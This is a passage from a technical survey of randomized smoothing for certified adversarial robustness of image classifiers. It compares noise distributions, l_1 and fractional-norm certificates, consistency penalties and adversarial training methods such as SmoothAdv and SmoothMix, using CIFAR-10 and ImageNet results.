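The second result probably arises because each coordinate of a rotated noise vector is a weighted sum of thousands of independent draws. Such sums are close to Gaussian whatever the original distribution, so the network receives nearly the same noise in all three cases. The advantage therefore seems to depend on each pixel having its own bounded, uniform error. The first result suggests that convolutional layers benefit most from this when neighbouring inputs are also neighbours in a real image. Yang and colleagues describe the effect as a synergy between noise, architecture and data, but do not identify the mechanism.

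Yang and colleagues tested whether a developer could train on a noise distribution that is easier to learn from and certify with a different one. They used CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and included noise that might be easier for a network to remove because it has more mass near zero than Gaussian noise. For every noise they tried, clean accuracy was highest when the network had trained on that same noise. A network trained with Gaussian noise keeps its converted l_1 certificate, but it is therefore poorly suited to certification with uniform noise. The experiment covered a single noise level and did not measure certified radii.

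The l_1 formulas themselves can also be improved. *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) uses the fact that valid images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so an attacker cannot use perturbations that leave this range. The resulting formulas give significantly larger l_1 certificates for existing classifiers, without retraining them or changing the noise.

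### Splitting noise

At the high noise levels that large l_1 radii require, uniform noise leaves most of the values in an image with no information about the original. If a pixel value lies between 0 and 1 and the noise lies between −λ and λ, with λ above 0.5, then any noisy value between 1 − λ and λ has the same probability density whatever the original value was, so it contains no information about the pixel. At σ = 3.5, λ is 6.06, and this uninformative range, from −5.06 to 6.06, contains 92% of the noisy values. In a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, only about 250 of the 3,072 values contain any information about the image, and the network has to learn to ignore the others, which vary widely.

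Splitting noise, which Levine and Feizi use for their deterministic l_1 certificate, avoids this problem. It cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at a random threshold between 0 and 2λ and replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of the piece that contains it. If the threshold is 1 or more, there is no cut and the pixel value becomes 0.5.

With λ = 1, for example, a pixel value of 0.3 becomes 0.4 if the threshold is 0.8, because 0.3 falls in the piece from 0 to 0.8. The same value becomes 0.6 if the threshold is 0.2, and 0.5 if the threshold is 1.5.

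The value 0.5 is the only one without information about the pixel, and it occurs exactly as often as the uninformative values of additive uniform noise with the same λ. In fact, a fixed function of each noisy value z turns additive uniform noise into splitting noise with independent thresholds:

- if z is below 1 − λ, the result is (z + λ)/2;
- if z is between 1 − λ and λ, the result is 0.5;
- if z is above λ, the result is (z − λ + 1)/2.

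An ideal network could apply this function itself and do equally well under either noise, so any difference in p_A must come from how easily a real network learns with each. It is easier to learn to ignore a single constant than a range of values eleven units wide.

With the same thresholds for x and x + δ, the probability that any pixel value receives a different replacement is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), by the sum over coordinates given earlier (a union bound). When all replacements match, the network receives the same input in both cases and gives the same vote. The vote share of any class therefore changes by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), which makes it Lipschitz with constant 1/(2λ) in the l_1 norm. At worst, the top class loses this much and the runner-up gains it, so the prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖₁ is below λ(p_A − p_B).

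If a single rival has all the remaining votes, this radius equals the 2λ(p_A − 1/2) of additive uniform noise.

Levine and Feizi make all pixels share one source of randomness. Before training, they pseudorandomly choose a fixed offset for each pixel. They then draw one base threshold and add it to every offset, wrapping around at 2λ. Each pixel's threshold is still uniform between 0 and 2λ, as the certificate requires.

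Image files store pixel values in 255 steps, so the base threshold's effect depends only on which gap between steps it falls in. This leaves 2λ × 255 possible positions, or about 3,100 at σ = 3.5. The procedure runs the network once for each position and counts the predictions for each class, which gives exact class shares and a certificate with no probability of failure. At this noise level, it took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.44 seconds for 100,000 samples of additive noise on the same graphics card.

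The offsets are essential at high noise levels. If all pixels shared one threshold, the image would turn uniformly grey whenever that threshold was 1 or more. At σ = 3.5, this would happen in 92% of the runs. The particular choice of offsets matters little, since the best certified accuracies at each radius stayed within 0.65 percentage points of each other across three random seeds.

This shortcut does not work with additive uniform noise. Suppose two pixels always receive the same noise, between −0.5 and 0.5, and a classifier checks whether the first exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Shared noise leaves the difference unchanged, so the classifier always outputs yes for (0.8, 0.2) and no for (0.6, 0.4). The vote share for yes falls from 1 to 0 over an l_1 distance of 0.4, but the certificate would limit the fall to 0.4.

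Levine and Feizi trained with the same architecture and cross-entropy loss as Yang and colleagues and changed only the noise. In each epoch, they drew one random base threshold per image and used the same offsets as in certification. The table compares the deterministic method with their rerun of additive uniform noise on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Each row uses the noise level with the highest certified accuracy at that radius and gives the same network's clean accuracy.

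| l_1 radius | Additive: certified | Additive: clean | Splitting: certified | Splitting: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.5% | 84.0% | 72.3% | 81.5% |
| 1.0 | 58.4% | 78.7% | 63.1% | 77.9% |
| 2.0 | 43.2% | 73.1% | 51.3% | 68.0% |
| 3.0 | 26.0% | 62.5% | 42.7% | 65.4% |
| 4.0 | 17.1% | 53.4% | 33.6% | 65.4% |

At radius 4, splitting noise nearly doubles the certified accuracy of additive noise and raises clean accuracy by 12 percentage points. Both networks in that row use σ = 3.5, so the gain does not come from a different noise level. It does not come from an added penalty either, and splitting noise still beats additive noise with stability training, which reaches 27.1%. At radius 2, part of the gain comes from a higher noise level, which lowers clean accuracy. The best splitting network there uses σ = 3.0, while the best additive one uses σ = 1.75.

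To find the source of the gain, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent thresholds and ordinary random sampling. At σ = 0.15, all the methods performed about equally. At intermediate noise levels, the sampled version did no better than additive noise, so the benefit came from exact counting, which removes sampling error and makes it possible to certify inputs for which the top class has less than half of the votes. At high noise levels, the sampled version was already far ahead of additive noise, so most of the gain came from a better base classifier. The gap persisted when they put a denoising network in front of the classifier.

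### Extension to fractional p

In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, Levine and Feizi extend their method from l_1 to exponents below 1 by changing how it draws the thresholds. For p between 0 and 1, the l_p size of a perturbation is the sum of |δ_i|^p raised to the power 1/p. This is a quasi-norm, because it violates the triangle inequality. Changing k pixel values from 0 to 1 has size k in l_1 and k² in l_1/2. Small changes count for relatively more than in l_1, so these measures are closer to a count of the altered pixels. Attacks of this kind have not appeared in practice, and Levine and Feizi present their defence as a precaution.

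The l_1 proof works because the probability of separating two values grows in proportion to their distance. For fractional p, this probability should be |δ_i|^p/α, where α measures how much information the noise removes and has the same role as 2λ. Such a curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. To produce it, the method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into bins and makes the bin width random:

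- with probability (1 − p)/α, the width comes from a distribution on (0, 1) with density proportional to its (p − 1)th power;
- with probability p/α, the width is 1;
- with probability 1 − 1/α, there is no division and the pixel value is hidden.

A random shift then determines where the bin edges fall. Because the widths vary, a midpoint no longer identifies a bin, so the network receives both ends of the bin as separate input channels. As before, the union bound guarantees the prediction as long as the sum of |δ_i|^p is below α(p_A − p_B)/2. Raising this limit to the power 1/p gives the l_p radius.

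For p = 1/2, the noise separates two values one brightness step apart with probability 0.063/α, which is 16 times the probability under l_1 noise with the same α. Both kinds of noise separate values at opposite ends of the scale with probability 1/α. The network therefore receives much finer detail with p = 1/2, and its clean accuracy should be higher.

Levine and Feizi confirmed this on CIFAR-10. They compared the new noise with l_1 splitting noise, whose certificates they converted to fractional p. Since no pixel value can change by more than 1, an l_1 radius r above 1 implies an l_p radius of at least r^(1/p). They trained networks with noise augmentation alone and with stability training, and the table gives the results for noise augmentation alone.

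| Quasi-norm and radius | New noise: certified | New noise: clean | Converted from l_1: certified | Converted from l_1: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1/2, 10 | 56.7% | 73.2% | 42.7% | 60.4% |
| l_1/2, 40 | 38.0% | 70.6% | 23.5% | 60.4% |
| l_1/2, 80 | 5.0% | 70.6% | 1.3% | 60.4% |
| l_1/3, 90 | 55.7% | 74.6% | 35.0% | 60.4% |
| l_1/3, 360 | 38.2% | 74.6% | 18.5% | 60.4% |
| l_1/3, 720 | 6.9% | 74.6% | 0.9% | 60.4% |

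The radii look large only because of the units. An l_1/2 radius of 40 covers an attacker who changes six pixel values across their full range. The highest noise level tested, α = 18, limits the sum of |δ_i|^p to 9 and the radius to 81 for l_1/2 and 729 for l_1/3. These limits explain the low certified accuracy in the last row for each quasi-norm.

These certificates are also deterministic, but removing the randomness is harder than for l_1 because the possible bins are no longer equally likely. Levine and Feizi used an optimization program to closely approximate the ideal distribution with 1,000α equally likely outcomes, which requires 18,000 network runs per image at α = 18. A simpler scheme that gives all pixels the same random bin width had lower certified accuracy.

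The construction cannot handle exponents above 1. For a fixed bin width, the probability of separating two values increases linearly with their distance until it reaches 1, then stays there. Mixing several widths can only produce curves whose slope never increases with distance, while the slope of |δ_i|^p does increase when p is above 1. Deterministic l_2 certificates at ImageNet scale would therefore need a different approach.

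## Penalising disagreement between noisy copies

Noise augmentation treats every noisy copy of an image as a separate training example. The certified radius depends on how many copies the classifier assigns to the same class, so several training objectives add a term that rewards agreement or pushes down the strongest rival class. These terms contain no norm, so a developer can use them with any smoothing noise. In direct l_1 measurements, one of them, stability training, gave large gains under additive uniform noise and much smaller gains under splitting noise.

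### Stability training

Li and colleagues, who also proved one of the early Gaussian radii, introduced stability training. Yang and colleagues give its loss as

L = −log f(x)_y + w × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)),

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities on the clean image, f(x + δ) is the list on a noisy copy, and w is the penalty weight. The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p_c × log(p_c/q_c) over all classes c. It is zero when the two lists are equal and large when q gives little probability to a class that is likely under p.

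The label appears only in the first term, which uses the clean image. A noisy copy gets its training signal through the clean prediction, so the penalty is necessary. With w = 0, the network would train on clean images alone and would not learn to handle the noise.

### Consistency regularization

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, leave the clean image out and compare the noisy copies with their own average. Let f̄(x) be the mean of f(x + δ) over the noise. The published version of the loss by Jeong and Shin is the average over δ of

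−log f(x + δ)_y + w × KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) + η × H(f̄(x)).

The first term is ordinary noise augmentation. H is the entropy, the sum of −p_c × log p_c, which is 0 if one class has all the probability and 2.30 if ten classes are equally likely. Jeong and Shin fix the entropy term's weight η at 0.5 and adjust only w.

The entropy term is there because a network can make its predictions agree by spreading the probability almost evenly over the classes on every copy. Jeong and Shin often saw this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when they used the KL term alone with a large weight.

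The method needs at least two noisy copies per image, because with only one, the average prediction is the same as that copy's prediction and the KL term is zero. Two copies are usually enough. Training a CIFAR-10 network this way took 8.7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 4.6 hours for noise augmentation.

### The ADRE regularizer

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, propose a term that they call ADRE, for "adaptive radius enhancing". Their loss is the average over δ of

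−log f(x + δ)_y + w × log f̄(x)_c,

where c is the wrong class with the highest average probability. The added term falls as that probability falls.

For an image that the smoothed classifier gets right, c is the runner-up class, and the term widens the gap between p_A and p_B. For a misclassified image, c is the winning class, and the term shrinks the radius around the wrong answer. ADRE also works with a single noisy copy because it does not measure disagreement directly. Feng and colleagues used one copy on ImageNet and averaged over eight on CIFAR-10.

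They also tried rewarding the certified radius of whichever class was leading, regardless of the label. Training was unstable and could end in bad solutions, because a network that is confidently wrong on every copy also has a large radius. The KL penalties also ignore the label. They push the predictions for different copies towards agreement, and only the cross-entropy term determines which class the copies agree on.

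### A confident, a split and an unsure image

Suppose a network distinguishes only cats and dogs, and all three images in the table show cats. Each image has two noisy copies. The penalties appear without their weights.

| | Confident | Split | Unsure but steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat", clean image | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "cat", noisy copies | 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.60 and 0.60 |
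| Correct votes | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Cross-entropy on the noisy copies | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Stability: KL from the clean prediction | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Consistency: KL from the average | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Consistency: entropy of the average | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ADRE: log of the average for "dog" | −2.59 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

The two images have similar cross-entropies, although the split image loses half its votes and the steady one loses none. Both KL penalties clearly distinguish them. With w = 10, the consistency penalty adds 2.5 to the split image's loss and nothing to the steady one's, so training concentrates on the image that is losing votes.

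ADRE gives the split and the steady image the same value because their average predictions are equal. Jeong and Shin object to this kind of averaging in general. Certification counts votes, so a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 on every copy already has the largest possible radius, but an objective based on average probabilities still pushes that probability towards 1. They looked at one MNIST image under 10,000 noise samples and found that consistency regularization produced lower but steadier confidence than the other methods. Stability training did not produce the same steadiness.

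The KL penalties almost vanish on confident images, but ADRE does not. If every copy gives "dog" a probability t, the derivative of the ADRE loss with weight w with respect to the difference between the network's two class scores is t + w(1 − t). For w = 0.1, this is 0.55 at t = 0.5 and 0.109 at t = 0.01, compared with 0.50 and 0.01 for plain cross-entropy. ADRE therefore changes the gradient little for ambiguous images but makes it about eleven times as large for confident ones, which may be why Feng and colleagues use weights of only 0.05 to 0.3.

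### Using the penalties for other norms

Like noise augmentation, all three losses use the noise only by sampling it, so adapting them to another norm just means changing the distribution of δ. With splitting noise, the altered image replaces x + δ.

The argument for consistency regularization also applies to other noise distributions. Jeong and Shin consider images that the smoothed classifier gets right but with a radius below a target r. Under Gaussian noise, these are the images with p_A below Φ(r/σ). If the prediction is the same on every noisy copy, p_A is 1 and there are no such images. Changing the noise distribution changes only this threshold, and perfect agreement still meets it. For r = 1 and σ = 1, the threshold is 0.84 under Gaussian noise, 0.79 under uniform noise and 0.88 under Laplace noise. Jeong and Shin name Laplace noise for l_1 as a possible extension.

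Feng and colleagues justify ADRE by the gap p_A − p_B, since the Gaussian radius is at least a constant times this gap. This justification applies even more directly to splitting noise, where the l_1 radius is exactly λ(p_A − p_B).

However, a term that acts mainly on confident images, as ADRE does, may help less with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, because removing the last few wrong votes enlarges the Gaussian radius far more than the uniform one.

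### Stability training in l_1

Yang and colleagues compared four ways of training: noise augmentation, the loss on the averaged prediction, adversarial training and stability training. Stability training tended to give the best results with w = 6, a weight taken from Carmon and colleagues' work on robust training with unlabelled images. Yang and colleagues then retrained their best l_1 networks, which use additive uniform noise. The table gives certified accuracy at each l_1 radius, using the best noise level for that radius.

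| Dataset and training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise augmentation | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |
| ImageNet, noise augmentation | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| ImageNet, stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |

The gain increases with the radius. On CIFAR-10, it rises from zero at radius 0.5 to 10 percentage points at radius 4. On ImageNet, it is 14 percentage points at radius 4.

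These figures do not show the loss in clean accuracy, and the best noise level can differ with and without stability training. Levine and Feizi reran the CIFAR-10 experiments and reported both clean accuracy and noise level. At some radii, the best networks with and without stability training use the same noise level, which allows a direct comparison.

| Noise and l_1 radius | Certified: without | Certified: with | Clean: without | Clean: with |
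|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, σ = 0.5, radius 0.5 | 70.5% | 71.1% | 84.0% | 78.8% |
| Uniform, σ = 1.75, radius 2 | 43.2% | 47.1% | 73.1% | 63.3% |
| Uniform, σ = 2.5, radius 3 | 26.0% | 38.6% | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| Splitting, σ = 3.5, radius 4 | 33.6% | 36.5% | 65.4% | 55.0% |

At a fixed noise level, stability training lowers clean accuracy by 5 to 10 points in every row. The gain in certified accuracy is clearly larger than this loss only in the third row.

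For the largest radii under uniform noise, stability training compares more favourably with noise augmentation if the developer can also change the noise level. At radius 4, noise augmentation does best at σ = 3.5, with 17.1% certified accuracy and 53.4% clean accuracy, while stability training does best at σ = 2.5, with 27.1% and 57.5%. To be certified at this radius, an image needs a p_A of 0.83 at σ = 3.5 and 0.96 at σ = 2.5. Stability training brings enough images to the higher p_A that the developer can use less noise.

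Stability training helps far less with splitting noise. It lowers the best certified accuracy by between 1 and 2 points at every tested radius up to 2.5 and makes no difference at radius 3. At radius 4 it raises certified accuracy by 2.8 points but lowers clean accuracy by 10.4 points. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi also found that it seemed to reduce clean accuracy under splitting noise, especially at high noise levels. Plain noise augmentation is therefore the better default for developers who already use splitting noise, unless only the largest radii matter.

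### Possible reasons for the difference

Levine and Feizi leave the cause open, and the explanations below are conjectures.

Splitting noise may already provide most of what stability training adds. Under additive uniform noise, the uninformative values vary so widely that the network can assign different classes to two copies of the same image. Matching both copies to the clean prediction would teach the network to ignore this variation, but splitting noise already removes much of it. The results for uniform noise fit this explanation, since the gain from stability training rises from 0.6 points at σ = 0.5 to 12.6 at σ = 2.5. But the radius also increases with the noise in these rows, so they do not separate the effect of the noise from that of the radius.

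The loss of clean accuracy may come from hard images. If the noise hides so much that the network cannot classify most copies correctly, the network can still lower the KL penalty by giving every copy the same wrong class or the same vague prediction. Easy images would then gain correct votes while hard ones lost them. This would raise certified accuracy at large radii and lower it at small ones, as happened with splitting noise.

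Using clean images in training may take capacity away from the noisy copies, because the network must also classify an input that never occurs in certification at high noise levels. Jeong and Shin give a similar reason for the weak results of stability training in their experiments. But this burden is the same under both kinds of noise, so it does not explain why splitting noise gains less.

The weight of 6 could also be wrong, and a smaller one might preserve more clean accuracy, particularly under splitting noise. Yang and colleagues report no l_1 results for other weights, and Levine and Feizi matched their conditions as closely as possible.

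### Weaker results with Gaussian noise

Stability training gave a slightly smaller average certified radius in l_2 than noise augmentation when Jeong and Shin tested it on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, choosing the best of five weights for each noise level. The average radius was 0.421 compared with 0.424 at σ = 0.25, 0.521 compared with 0.525 at σ = 0.5, and 0.526 compared with 0.542 at σ = 1. Clean accuracy also fell by about 4 to 5 points.

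The large l_1 gains may not be due to the norm. They appear at noise levels that Jeong and Shin's Gaussian experiments, which stopped at σ = 1, did not cover. At σ = 0.5, uniform noise shows much the same pattern as Gaussian noise, with a gain of 0.6 points at l_1 radius 0.5 and a loss of 5 points in clean accuracy.

The two groups also used different penalties. Jeong and Shin write the loss with a cross-entropy between the clean and the noisy prediction, which equals a KL divergence plus the entropy of one of those predictions. This form rewards confidence as well as agreement, and a network can achieve both by predicting the same class with certainty for every image. This apparently happened at weights of 5, 10 and 20. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 10.8% at every radius from 0 to 1.75, about what a constant prediction scores on ten classes. Yang and colleagues used the KL divergence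 alone and had good results with a weight of 6, so a weight that works with one form may fail with the other.

### Converted results for consistency regularization and ADRE

Jeong and Shin, and Feng and colleagues, report measurements only for Gaussian noise and l_2 radii. A Gaussian l_2 certificate is also an l_1 certificate of the same size, so their results can still be compared with those for uniform noise.

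On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, ADRE with w = 0.1 raised certified accuracy at l_2 radius 1 from 23% to 30% and clean accuracy from 65% to 67%. Consistency regularization reached 38% at the same radius and σ. Plain augmentation with uniform noise reached 59% at l_1 radius 1. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in architecture, but the wide gap suggests that for l_1 the choice of noise matters more than the penalty. The obvious next step is to train with the consistency penalty on uniform or splitting noise.

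Gaussian noise is already a good choice for l_infinity, and a penalty that raises p_A under this noise enlarges the l_infinity and l_2 radii by the same factor.

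## Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Random noise rarely points in the direction that would most harm a smoothed classifier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces SmoothAdv, which searches for a perturbation that lowers the true class's average probability under the noise, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed image. With Gaussian noise, SmoothAdv raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at l_2 radius 1 from 22% to 38%, but the evidence for l_1 is much less favourable.

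### The search and the training step

For an image x with label y, SmoothAdv aims to find network weights that minimize

the maximum, over all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, of −log E[f(x' + δ)]_y,

where E is the average over the smoothing noise and ε is the attack radius. The search uses the network's probabilities because votes change in jumps and provide no gradient to follow. One training step works as follows:

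1. Draw m noise vectors from the smoothing noise and set x' = x.
2. Run the network on x' plus each noise vector and average the m probabilities of the true class.
3. Move x' a short step in the direction that raises the negative logarithm of this average fastest. If x' has left the ball of radius ε around x, return it to the nearest point of the ball, which is called projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until T steps are complete, always with the same noise vectors.
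5. Add the same noise vectors to the final x' and update the weights with ordinary cross-entropy on these m inputs.

Steps 2 to 4 are projected gradient descent, a standard attack. Salman and colleagues kept the noise vectors fixed because this seems to stabilize the search. On CIFAR-10 they used up to 8 noise vectors, 2 to 10 steps and attack radii from 0.25 to 2. They increased ε gradually from zero over the first ten epochs.

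After training, certification estimates p_A at the unperturbed image as usual, without using the attack. A weak attack can therefore make training less useful, but it cannot invalidate the certificate.

The training affects p_A at x because the averaged probability at x is at least as high as at the worst point in the ball, so raising the minimum raises the lower bound on the value at x. For a half-space base classifier and Gaussian noise, the connection is exact, and x has a certified radius of ε if class A still receives half of the votes at the worst point at distance ε. This isn't guaranteed for real networks, but in the experiments by Salman and colleagues, a larger attack radius ε raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered it at small ones, as expected.

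### Attacking the averaged prediction

The attack depends on the order of averaging and taking the logarithm. In the earlier two-class example, the true class has probability 0.9 on the first noisy copy and 0.1 on the second. The table compares a perturbation that mainly affects the first copy with one that mainly affects the second.

| | No attack | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
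| Probabilities of the true class | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.01 |
| Correct votes | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Loss of the averaged prediction | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.79 |
| Average of the two losses | 1.20 | 1.61 | 2.36 |

Attacking the averaged prediction results in perturbation 1, which removes the true class's only vote, while attacking the average loss results in perturbation 2, which makes a wrong answer more confident but changes no vote. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacking the average loss and found it ineffective.

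In step 5, SmoothAdv uses the average of the losses, as noise augmentation does. Yang and colleagues describe a version that uses the averaged prediction in both places.

Attacking the base classifier on the clean image works less well than attacking the smoothed classifier. The noise is far larger than the perturbation, so a perturbation that fools the network without noise may have little effect on the votes under noise. Salman and colleagues trained networks on such perturbations, with and without adding noise afterwards, and both versions had noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv.

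The number of noise vectors matters more for testing a classifier than for training one. In testing, an attack that used one noise vector was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier, and adding vectors kept strengthening it up to about 128. Training with more vectors also tended to raise certified accuracy, but a single vector was enough for large gains on ImageNet.

### The choice of attack ball

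The choice of norm affects two parts of SmoothAdv. The noise distribution determines which certificate is available, and the attack ball determines which perturbations the search considers. A developer can change either one without changing the other.

Salman and colleagues searched only l_2 balls. The rules for other norms follow from the same principle of taking the step of a given size that raises the loss most according to the gradient. The examples use a gradient of (3, −4, 0) with step size 1, then project the perturbation (3, −4, 0) onto a ball of radius 2.

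| Ball | Step | Example | Projection | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | change only the coordinate with the largest gradient | (0, −1, 0) | shrink all absolute values by the same amount, stopping at zero | (0.5, −1.5, 0) |
| l_2 | follow the gradient, rescaled to the step size | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | rescale to length 2 | (1.2, −1.6, 0) |
| l_infinity | change every coordinate by the full step, with the gradient's sign | (1, −1, 0) | clip each coordinate at ±2 | (2, −2, 0) |

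The l_1 step is poorly suited to short searches because it changes only one coordinate at a time. Ten steps change at most ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and no value can usefully change by more than 1. Spreading each step over several coordinates with large gradients would explore more of the ball.

Splitting noise, which gave the best l_1 results in earlier sections, causes a more serious problem. With fixed thresholds, a tiny change in a pixel value almost never changes the midpoint that replaces it, so the gradient in step 3 is zero. The vote shares change smoothly when averaged over all thresholds, but estimating the slope of this average directly takes two network runs for each pixel value. SmoothAdv therefore needs a different search method to work with splitting noise.

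Salman and colleagues tested an attack that doesn't need the network's gradient. For Gaussian noise, it multiplies each noise vector by the network's output and averages the results to estimate the direction of the smoothed classifier's gradient. The attack was weak, probably because the estimate varies too much between samples.

Training with an attack ball that doesn't match the certificate leaves the guarantee valid but may waste effort. For example, a developer who wants l_1 certificates might train with an l_2 ball of radius 1. This ball contains every perturbation of l_1 norm 1, but also perturbations spread over the whole image with an l_1 norm of 55. Learning to resist those could reduce accuracy without helping the l_1 certificate.

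A ball can also exclude the relevant attacks. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by two brightness steps produces a perturbation with an l_infinity norm of only 2/255 but an l_1 norm of 24, so a search within an l_1 ball of radius 1 would not find it.

For Gaussian noise, an l_2 ball is a reasonable default whatever the target norm, because the certificate depends only on the perturbation's Euclidean length. An l_infinity ball of radius 2/255 fits inside an l_2 ball of radius 0.435 and touches it at the corners, so using it would concentrate the search on the attacks of interest. The l_2 experiments cannot show whether this would raise p_A more than using the l_2 ball.

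### Results outside l_2

When Yang and colleagues replicated the adversarially trained l_1 results of Teng and colleagues for Laplace noise, noise augmentation alone did just as well. The search for adversarial examples therefore seems to have added little or nothing, although it helped greatly with Gaussian noise in l_2. The l_1 search may have been too weak, or Yang and colleagues may have tuned noise augmentation better.

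This result covers only Laplace noise. For their final l_1 networks, which use uniform noise, Yang and colleagues preferred stability training.

SmoothAdv's certified accuracy of 38% at l_2 radius 1 also holds at l_1 radius 1, but it is far below the 59% for uniform noise with noise augmentation alone.

The l_infinity results, which Salman and colleagues also obtained by converting l_2 certificates, are more encouraging. On CIFAR-10, they certified 68.2% of test images at l_infinity radius 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. The best earlier result they list, by Carmon and colleagues, was 63.8% with a clean accuracy of 80.7%. Salman and colleagues chose the best of all their networks at this radius, including some trained with extra data, so the gain may not come from the attack alone.

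The ImageNet comparison is cleaner. At l_infinity radius 1/255, SmoothAdv certified 38.2% of images, compared with 28.6% for the networks of Cohen and colleagues under the same conversion. Its clean accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 57.2% for their networks. The l_infinity radius is rounded from 0.99/255, which corresponds to an l_2 radius of 1.5. These figures show that training with an l_2 attack can improve l_infinity certificates, but they cover only very small perturbations.

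### SmoothMix

SmoothAdv assigns the original label to every perturbed image, so it must keep the attack radius small enough for that label to remain correct. *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) searches further from the original image and uses the resulting images differently.

They start from the observation that smoothed classifiers are often overconfident on adversarial images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the true class received on average 66% of the votes on clean test images. After attacks with l_2 norm up to 5, the strongest wrong class received 82%.

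A confident wrong prediction on an adversarial image limits the certified radius of the original image, because certified regions with different predictions cannot overlap. Suppose an adversarial image lies at an l_2 distance of 2 from the original and a wrong class receives 99% of its votes. At σ = 0.5, this wrong prediction has a certified radius of 1.16, so the original image's certified radius is at most 0.84. The same argument applies in any norm with a valid certificate.

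SmoothMix uses the attack steps of SmoothAdv without projection to find an adversarial image x̃. It then draws a random share s between 0 and 1/2 and creates a mixed training example:

- the input is (1 − s)x + s x̃;
- the target is (1 − s) times the average prediction on x, plus s times equal probabilities for all classes.

For example, if there are ten classes and the average prediction gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the target for "cat" at s = 0.4 is 0.58. The loss is the ordinary noise-augmentation loss plus the cross-entropy on noisy copies of this mixed example, multiplied by a penalty weight w. The share is at most one half because x̃ may still look like the original class, in which case training the network to be completely unsure about it could do harm.

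The search has no explicit attack radius, but T steps of size α can move at most αT from the starting image. On CIFAR-10, this limit was 2, 4 and 8 for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. On MNIST, SmoothMix worked best without an additional l_2 limit. An optional variant replaces the clean image in the ordinary loss with the image after the first attack step, which adds some of the effect of SmoothAdv without a second search.

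All of these results are for l_2. To adapt the method to another norm, a developer would change the noise and the step rule and choose αT in that norm's units. The mixing needs no change because, in every norm, a point a fraction s of the way along a line segment is s times the segment's length from the start.

### CAT-RS

Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, argue that training should not aim for the same robustness on every image. Their method, CAT-RS, chooses the loss for each image based on the share of its noisy copies that the network classifies correctly. Under heavy noise, some copies of a difficult image may contain too little information to classify, and fitting them could make the network memorize noise. Easy images have the opposite problem, since random sampling rarely produces a copy that the network misclassifies.

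For each image, the method draws four noisy copies and computes the fraction that the classifier labels correctly. It then draws K from a binomial distribution with four trials and this fraction as the success probability. The loss includes only the K copies with the lowest cross-entropy, or the one with the lowest if K is zero.

If K is 4, CAT-RS adds a worst-case loss. It searches an l_2 ball around each of the four noise vectors for the noise that moves the prediction furthest from a target, then trains on the worst of the four results. The loss is always added when all four predictions are correct, but only 32% of the time when three are correct and 6% when two are. The target is the vote shares from a separate network trained with noise augmentation, so ambiguous images have less extreme targets.

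Unlike SmoothAdv, CAT-RS searches for a separate perturbation for each noisy copy. A real attacker has to choose one perturbation before the noise is drawn, so CAT-RS is really searching for rare, difficult noise. SmoothAdv does much the same thing when it uses a single noise vector.

Jeong and colleagues report mainly l_2 results, with some l_infinity results on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, CAT-RS had an l_2 ACR of 0.815, compared with 0.790 for SmoothAdv and 0.773 for SmoothMix. ACR suits CAT-RS well, because Sun and colleagues criticize ACR for rewarding gains on easy images, and CAT-RS applies its worst-case loss to those images.

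The vote count works with any noise, but the worst-case loss needs changes for l_1. Under uniform noise, a perturbed noise vector can leave the cube and produce an input that never occurs in certification, so the search should clip the vector to the cube. The worst-case loss may also help less, because the last few wrong votes matter much less for the uniform radius than for the Gaussian one. The loss for difficult images seems more promising for uniform noise.

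### Training cost

The attack multiplies the computation needed for training because each of its steps requires a forward and a backward pass through the network for every noisy copy. SmoothAdv takes m(T + 1) passes per image, and the two later methods take about m(T + 2). The table applies these counts to published settings and includes three methods without an attack. *MACER* introduces one of them, a method of the same name designed to maximize the certified radius directly. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) contrasts MACER with SmoothAdv as an attack-free approach.

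| Method and dataset | Noisy copies | Attack steps | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 1 | none | 1 |
| Consistency regularization, CIFAR-10 | 2 | none | 2 |
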